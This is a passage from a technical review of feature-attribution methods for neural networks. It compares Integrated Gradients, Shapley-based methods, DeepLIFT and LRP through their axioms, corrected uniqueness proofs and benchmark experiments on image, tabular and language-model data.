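The functions x₁·x₂ and x₁²·x₂ show more clearly how the two methods differ. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both functions are 1 at the input and 0 at the other three corners of the unit square. Baseline Shapley uses only the values at the corners, so it gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2) for both functions. IG also gives (1/2, 1/2) for x₁·x₂, but it gives (2/3, 1/3) for x₁²·x₂ because x₁ enters the product twice.

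In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give a general rule for products of powers with a zero baseline: Baseline Shapley splits the output equally among the features that appear, while IG splits it in proportion to their exponents. If x₁ has an exponent of 100 and x₂ an exponent of 1, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the output. Baseline Shapley gives it half, which they consider naive. The rule also implies that the two methods agree on any sum of products in which no feature has an exponent above 1.

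IG therefore breaks consistency, one of the three properties that Lundberg and Lee use to justify SHAP. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that switching the feature on adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are on. Replacing x₁·x₂ with x₁²·x₂ doesn't change what switching either feature on adds, yet IG's attribution to x₂ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Whether this is a fault depends on whether intermediate values matter. At x₁ = 1/2, the slope with respect to x₂ is 1/2 in the first function and 1/4 in the second, so x₂ has less effect there. If x₁ is the dose of a drug, that difference is part of how the model behaves. But if x₁ records whether someone has a bank account, a value of 1/2 means nothing, and I see little reason to let it affect the explanation.

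Sundararajan and Najmi give one axiom in favor of each method. IG satisfies proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216. IG divides it 180 to 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the features, while Baseline Shapley divides it 170 to 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the axiom with investors who pool their money and share the return in proportion to their contributions. They admit that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

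Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it does not lower its attribution. IG violates this for the function min(x₁, x₂). When x₁ goes from 1 to 4 and x₂ stays at 3, the output rises from 1 to 3, but IG's attribution to x₁ falls from 1 to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller feature. Baseline Shapley's attribution to x₁ rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

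### Is IG the only method that satisfies its axioms?

The 2017 paper argued for IG's uniqueness with two statements, Proposition 2 and Theorem 1, that are both false as written. A path method adds up gradients along some path from baseline to input, and IG is the path method that uses the straight line. According to Proposition 2, only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and dummy (which the paper calls Sensitivity(b)). According to Theorem 1, IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if two features get equal attributions whenever swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input.

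The paper took Proposition 2 from a cost-sharing theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, object that Friedman assumed costs that never fall as demand rises, and cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that Friedman's setting excludes. For example, a path for x₁·x₂ can go once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Adding up the gradients along this path gives x₁ an attribution of −1 and x₂ an attribution of 2. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no path that moves steadily toward the input could give x₁ a negative attribution here.

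Lundstrom and colleagues repair the proposition by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if no feature lowers the output when it moves from its baseline value toward its input value. The remaining methods are the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Baseline Shapley is such an average, so the repaired proposition gives no reason to prefer IG over it. Sundararajan and colleagues had already acknowledged that Shapley-Shubik satisfies all their axioms if one allows averages over several paths.

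The idea behind Theorem 1 is sound. For x₁·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it, so a path that bulges to one side treats two symmetric features unequally. But the axiom applies only when the two features have equal values. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) constructed a rule that takes the straight line in that case and a curve otherwise, which preserves symmetry but is not IG. They call their rule artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cited the theorem as established.

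Lerma and Lucas also correct the proof of completeness, which requires the network to have a gradient at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. IG is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because x₁ = x₂ along the whole line and the function has no gradient there.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four characterizations of IG that do hold. Two of them use affine scale invariance, the requirement that changing a feature's units or zero point not change the attributions. IG and Baseline Shapley both satisfy it.

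| Methods considered | Axioms that only IG satisfies |
|---|---|
| Those that follow a single path without turning back | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
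| All methods with a baseline, for functions that equal their Taylor series | products of powers split by exponent, continuity under Taylor approximation |

The first result fixes Theorem 1. Changing units can stretch any box into any other, so affine scale invariance forces the path to have the same shape in every box. If the path is straight when the features are equal, it is therefore always straight. But the result considers only single-path methods, which excludes Baseline Shapley from the start. The third result uses symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if the output is at least as steep in one feature as in another throughout the box, the first feature gets at least as much attribution per unit of change. In the cube example the two slopes are always equal, so both features must get the same amount per unit. IG gives each feature 36 per unit, while Baseline Shapley gives x₁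 34 and x₂ 46.

IG's uniqueness has now been rigorously proved, but it is a reason to prefer IG to Baseline Shapley only if one already accepts proportionality, the split by exponent or a similar assumption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method".

### Is SHAP the only method that satisfies its axioms?

Lundberg and Lee stated in their Theorem 1 that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, consistency and missingness (a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution). They based it on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young, who also assumed symmetry. Lundberg and Lee claimed that this assumption was redundant because consistency implies symmetry.

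Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with a method that always adds the features in the same order and credits each with the resulting change in output. This method satisfies all three properties. For x₁·x₂·x₃ with every feature at 1 and a zero baseline, adding the first two features changes nothing, so the third gets the whole output of 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reaches the same conclusion with a counterexample of the same kind. Two features each produce an output of 1 alone and 3 together. The fixed order gives them 2 and 1, although they are interchangeable. van Batenburg also locates the error: Lundberg and Lee's proof swaps two features at a step that is valid only if symmetry already holds. Their printed formula has a further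 problem when a feature is missing. In one example with three features, one of them missing, the attributions add up to 1 although the output is 2.

The thesis proves a corrected theorem, which adds a symmetry condition and applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present. The correction does little to weaken the case for SHAP, since hardly anyone would defend a method that favours a feature for its place in a list. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes a given payoff v(S) for each subset S of features. It does not specify how to obtain v from a model, and different choices of v produce very different attributions.

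### Credit for a feature the model never uses

SHAP's official choice for v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice can attribute output to a feature the model ignores. Their example is the model f(x, y) = y², which ignores x. Almost all of their data is split equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a very rare case is (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output for the rare case is 25. Because x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, learning that x = 5 raises the expected output to 25. Learning that y = 5 has the same effect. SHAP therefore divides the difference of 22.5 equally and attributes 11.25 to each feature.

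The Shapley axioms still hold for v, in which x is informative, but the dummy axiom fails for the model. Someone auditing a loan model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that uses three of its ten features. Computing SHAP values directly from the training data gave the other seven features non-zero attributions. With continuous data, there may be no other person who shares any of someone's exact values. Each feature alone then identifies that person, and all features get equal attributions whatever the model does. Averaging over similar people avoids this, but the result then depends on how similar they have to be.

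In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee replied for the SHAP side by distinguishing two versions of SHAP. The observational version uses the conditional expectations above. The interventional version fills in the unknown features from the dataset without regard to the known ones, which amounts to averaging Baseline Shapley over many baselines, and it gives x zero in the y² example. They argue that the observational version describes the data, the interventional version describes the model, and the right choice depends on the question.

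They give an example for each:

- **Loans.** They trained a model to predict defaults and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order of their attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional order.
- **Genes.** They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also credits genes that the model dropped.

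The loan result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional attribution of a feature is exactly the change in output that results from setting the feature to its average. The gene example is better evidence that the observational version has a use, but Chen and colleagues also report that the interventional version can reflect the correlations if the model is an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. They conclude that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI, which concedes much of Sundararajan and Najmi's point. They also see a use for the observational version in auditing, because credit for an excluded feature can reveal that the model relies on a stand-in for it.

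*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes this question as a source of controversy and runs its own fairness test with both versions. Like the interventional version, IG gives zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores, because the model's slope with respect to that feature is zero everywhere.

### Expected Gradients and mixed inputs

Lundberg and Lee's group also produced a method that combines IG with SHAP's use of data. Expected Gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), averages IG over baselines drawn from the dataset:

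EGᵢ(x) = average over baselines x′ of IGᵢ(x, x′)

Expected Gradients produces attributions that add up to the output at x minus the average output, the same total as SHAP's. In the y² example, it gives 22.5 to y and nothing to x. It also removes the need for a single baseline, so a black pixel no longer gets zero automatically. Lundstrom and colleagues show that it satisfies IG's axioms, with completeness and symmetry restated for a distribution of baselines. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that some baselines suit a given image better than others, and proposes weighting them instead of counting them all equally.

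Sundararajan and colleagues objected to Shapley methods for deep networks on practical grounds, both because the methods require a lot of computation and because their edge routes pass through mixtures of input and baseline. With a black baseline, these mixtures are photographs with some pixels blacked out, while IG's intermediate images are only darker versions of the original. The researchers speculated that a network might respond oddly to such mixtures because its training data contained nothing like them, but they did not test this.

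Expected Gradients loses part of IG's advantage here, because a straight line between two photographs passes through blends of both. Only the observational version of SHAP stays with realistic inputs, but it can credit features that the model ignores, and it takes a lot of computation. Even for a linear model with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues' exact method needs a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of features, although the result can be reused for every input.

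## How the methods compare in experiments

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the network responds to. Researchers usually test this by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the class score falls, which should be a large drop if the attributions are faithful.

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted this test because a photograph with altered pixels may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the score can fall for that reason alone. They had a similar objection to measuring how much of the attribution lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. In one of their images, IG highlighted pixels on the leaf behind a cabbage butterfly. The leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly, yet this measure would count those pixels against IG. Most later experiments have some version of these problems.

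### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues wanted a numerical test because people tend to prefer heatmaps that match their own expectations. They defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group S of n features,

sum of the attributions in S = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to zero)

When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is completeness with a zero baseline. When n is 1, each feature's attribution must equal the fall in output from removing that feature alone. Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in output, satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction.

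No attribution method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n when features interact. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires attributions of (1, 1). Removing both features also lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the attributions to add up to 1.

Ancona and colleagues claim in Proposition 4 that the five methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n if and only if the model is linear. Their proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model has a pair of interacting features. The model x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear, but IG and Occlusion-1 both give its features attributions of x₁² and x₂², which satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. The proposition holds only as a claim about all five methods together, because Gradient × Input gives twice those values and so violates Sensitivity-n.

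Because a perfect result is generally out of reach, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to one. For each input and each value of n, they removed 100 random groups of n features and computed the correlation between the groups' total attributions and the resulting changes in output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ImageNet and IMDB (film reviews). For MNIST, they used two architectures and four nonlinearities.

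Occlusion-1 was best at finding the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. One image of a zero shows why. IG gave high attributions to the background in the middle of the digit, and Occlusion-1 did not. Removing pixels in Occlusion-1's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels IG's order had the larger effect. A single background pixel hardly matters, while a group of them does. (The pixel values ran from −1 for background to 1 for a stroke, so setting a background pixel to zero turned it grey.)

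DeepLIFT's results were very close to IG's on most networks, and Ancona and colleagues consider it a good, faster approximation of IG. The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a review word by word and multiplies its stored values by "gates". DeepLIFT breaks completeness at such products, as it did for ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). This happens because the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so each factor receives credit for the whole output. An LSTM has these products at every word, so the errors can build up.

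ε-LRP matched Gradient × Input on ReLU networks, as the theory predicts, and failed with sigmoid and softplus. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that equals about 0.69 at z = 0, so dividing its output by z causes the same trouble as with the sigmoid.

Two other results limit what the close match between DeepLIFT and IG can show. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and had nearly perfect correlations, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. DeepLIFT can also approximate IG well on a network where neither is accurate. On Inception V3, a much deeper ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

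### Erasing digits and finding DNA motifs

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT by turning one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They then erased up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image, starting with the largest differences. They measured success by how far this moved the network's log-odds toward the target digit, over 1,000 test images.

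In an MNIST experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did better than IG, Gradient × Input and Guided Backpropagation. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. IG did about as well as Gradient × Input, and using 10 integration steps instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and thresholds, the problems IG was meant to solve, are uncommon in networks trained on MNIST. If so, the experiment is a weak test of IG's main advantage.

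The second experiment in the DeepLIFT paper used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, with up to three copies each of two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, inserted into them. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present, which resembles the minimum function because neither pattern is enough alone. On this task, IG, Gradient × Input and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total attribution of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected the error. Using it in every layer added noise, so the best version kept Rescale in the convolutional layers. These results support the paper's argument about the minimum function, although the same researchers designed both the method and the tests.

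### LRP heatmaps that ignore the class

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the input. In *When Explanations Lie*, DeepLIFT passed such a test and LRP failed. The paper also explains why the heatmaps of several LRP rules hardly change when a network's later layers change.

Rules such as the z⁺-rule ignore negative contributions, so going back through a layer means multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector toward the same direction. The later layers and the choice of class determine the starting vector, so they can change the heatmap's scale but hardly its pattern. On VGG-16, the z⁺-rule gave almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same picture.

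DeepLIFT passed because its positive and negative contributions can influence each other during the backward pass. Without this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem, since it equals Gradient × Input on ReLU networks. A common compromise uses the basic rule in the final layers and a rule that separates positive from negative contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomisation mostly made this compromise's heatmaps stronger or weaker in places and left the fine detail unchanged.

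IG cannot fail in this way because it averages true gradients. However, a heatmap can pass the test by depending on every layer and still be wrong.

### What replaces a removed feature?

Removal tests replace features with a substitute value, and attributions can score better when their baseline matches that value. For the model x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 1), in a dataset where the average input is (2.5, 0), IG gives (3, 1) with a zero baseline and (0.5, 1) with the average as baseline. Both attributions are correct. Setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the output by 3 and by 1, which matches the first attribution. Setting each feature to its average instead lowers the output by 0.5 and by 1, which matches the second.

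Ancona and colleagues removed features by setting them to zero and gave IG and DeepLIFT zero baselines. Gradient × Input and ε-LRP use zero implicitly, so the comparison among these four methods was fair. The same test would put SHAP or Expected Gradients at a disadvantage, because they compare the input with typical data. It also cannot detect when IG with a zero baseline misses the importance of pixels that are already zero. Setting those pixels to zero changes nothing, so IG's zero attribution appears correct.

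ROAR (remove and retrain) addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It replaces the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new network on the modified data and measures how much accuracy falls. *When Explanations Lie* reports that IG did worse than a random ranking in the original ROAR experiments on images. But ROAR measures what a new network can learn without those features, so if two features carry the same information, removing the one that the original network used may not reduce accuracy at all.

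### Image benchmarks in 2026

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods, including IG and several of its variants but not DeepLIFT, LRP or SHAP. It tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. The three networks were ResNet-50 (convolutional), ViT-Base (a transformer) and CLIP (a transformer trained to match images with text).

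Their measures included insertion, which restores pixels in order of attribution and records how fast the network's confidence recovers, and deletion, which removes pixels in the same order. They also measured how much a heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. These are some of the ImageNet results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) |
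|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.773 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.196 |
| IG | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.350 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.363 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.477 |

Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Guided IG replaces IG's straight line with a path that adapts to the gradients. Grad-CAM has the best insertion score in the table and the worst deletion score. A coarse map quickly restores a whole recognisable object, but it also includes many pixels that are not needed for the prediction. IG scores much better than Grad-CAM on deletion and much worse on insertion, so which of the two looks more faithful depends on the measure.

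Averaged over all the datasets and measures, IG ranked eighth on ResNet-50, ninth on ViT-Base and fifth on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base, and Occlusion, which masks one patch of the image at a time, on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked eleventh on ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that averaging over noise helps with the erratic gradients of convolutional networks but blurs the more coherent gradients of transformers. The training objective seems to matter too, since the methods rank differently on CLIP and ViT-Base, which have similar architectures.

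The individual scores are more reliable than the rankings. The main table gives Grad-CAM an average ImageNet rank of 2.67 on ResNet-50, but the detailed results give 4.50. Two of the six measures also match each other for every method on ImageNet, so the average effectively counts one measure twice. The researchers rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which discards the signs and the total that completeness guarantees. As a result, IG's correct total cannot improve its score on infidelity, the measure that compares attributions with actual changes in output.

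Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested only whether heatmaps stay the same when an image is rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or made noisy. They discarded cases where the network's predicted class changed, because the heatmap ought to change too. They point out that earlier benchmarks, including the broad LATEC comparison, did not check for this. Grad-CAM was more stable than IG, GradientSHAP and LIME on all three datasets.

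This is weak evidence of faithfulness, as they acknowledge, since a method can consistently highlight the wrong pixels. The comparison also favors coarse heatmaps because it matches them pixel by pixel without undoing the rotation. A detailed IG heatmap that rotated exactly with the image would still score badly.

### Tabular data with known answers

Artificial data offers a way around removal, because the experimenter knows which features matter. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built three classification tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the correct class. The methods were IG, Gradient × Input, LIME, SHAP and a new one of Katakam's own, which filters the gradient using patterns from the training data. The main measure was the rank correlation between a method's attributions and the "true" ones, averaged over four runs:

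| Task | SHAP | IG | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.642 | 0.559 | 0.521 |
| Nonlinear, few features | 0.511 | 0.403 | 0.400 |
| Interactions | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.431 |

SHAP outperformed IG on all three tasks, and Katakam's method outperformed both. SHAP also assigned less attribution to the irrelevant features (16% on the linear task, compared with 24.5% for IG). SHAP took about 33 seconds per dataset, compared with 2 seconds for IG.

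This test used Deep SHAP, which is close to DeepLIFT averaged over many baselines, in this case 200 training examples. IG used only one baseline, the average input, so some of SHAP's lead may come from averaging over baselines. Katakam did not test Expected Gradients, which would have given IG the same benefit.

The "true" attributions are also open to question. On the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam computed them by applying Gradient × Input, which fails on saturated functions, to the formula that generated the data. They therefore describe that formula rather than the trained network, which the tested methods are meant to explain. The networks classified all of their training examples correctly, despite random errors in the labels, but only about 85% of new examples. They had evidently memorised some noise, so a method that assigns importance to an irrelevant feature may accurately reflect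 what the network does.

On real data, the advantage disappeared. Katakam ran ROAR on one dataset about income and one about credit card defaults, and scored each method by the area under its accuracy curve, where lower is better. IG was slightly ahead of SHAP on income (0.394 against 0.397) and slightly behind on defaults (0.381 against 0.376). On the income data, removing the top 5% to 10% of features raised accuracy a little for most methods, probably because other features carried the same information. Katakam concludes that no method dominates.

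### LRP on language models

Grammar provides another kind of known answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb is plural because of "keys". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, collected 29,000 examples from real text and tested whether attribution methods pick out the subject when a language model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They compared LRP, AttnLRP, two gradient methods and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions through a transformer's attention layers. One of their measures is 1 if the subject ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, averaged over the examples:

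| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| Gradient size | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

The ranking of the two LRP variants reverses between GPT-2 and Llama, and also between the larger versions of both models. The variants differ mainly in how they treat attention. LRP holds the attention weights constant, while AttnLRP passes relevance back through them. Arras and colleagues could not explain why passing relevance through the weights helps on one model and hurts on the other, since the models have mostly similar components.

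Gradient × Input performs no better than chance on GPT-2, although it equals ε-LRP on simple ReLU networks. LRP's special rules for attention and normalisation layers evidently make a large difference, so findings about LRP on older image networks do not apply to transformers. The test assumes that a model relies on the subject, but the model might also use other words that happen to agree with the verb.

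Arras and colleagues left IG out of their comparison because it takes more computation and requires a baseline, which users can't tune without known answers. IG scored lower in earlier tests of ALTI-Logit and its components. But one of those earlier benchmarks always labelled the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on the small GPT-2 model with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones.
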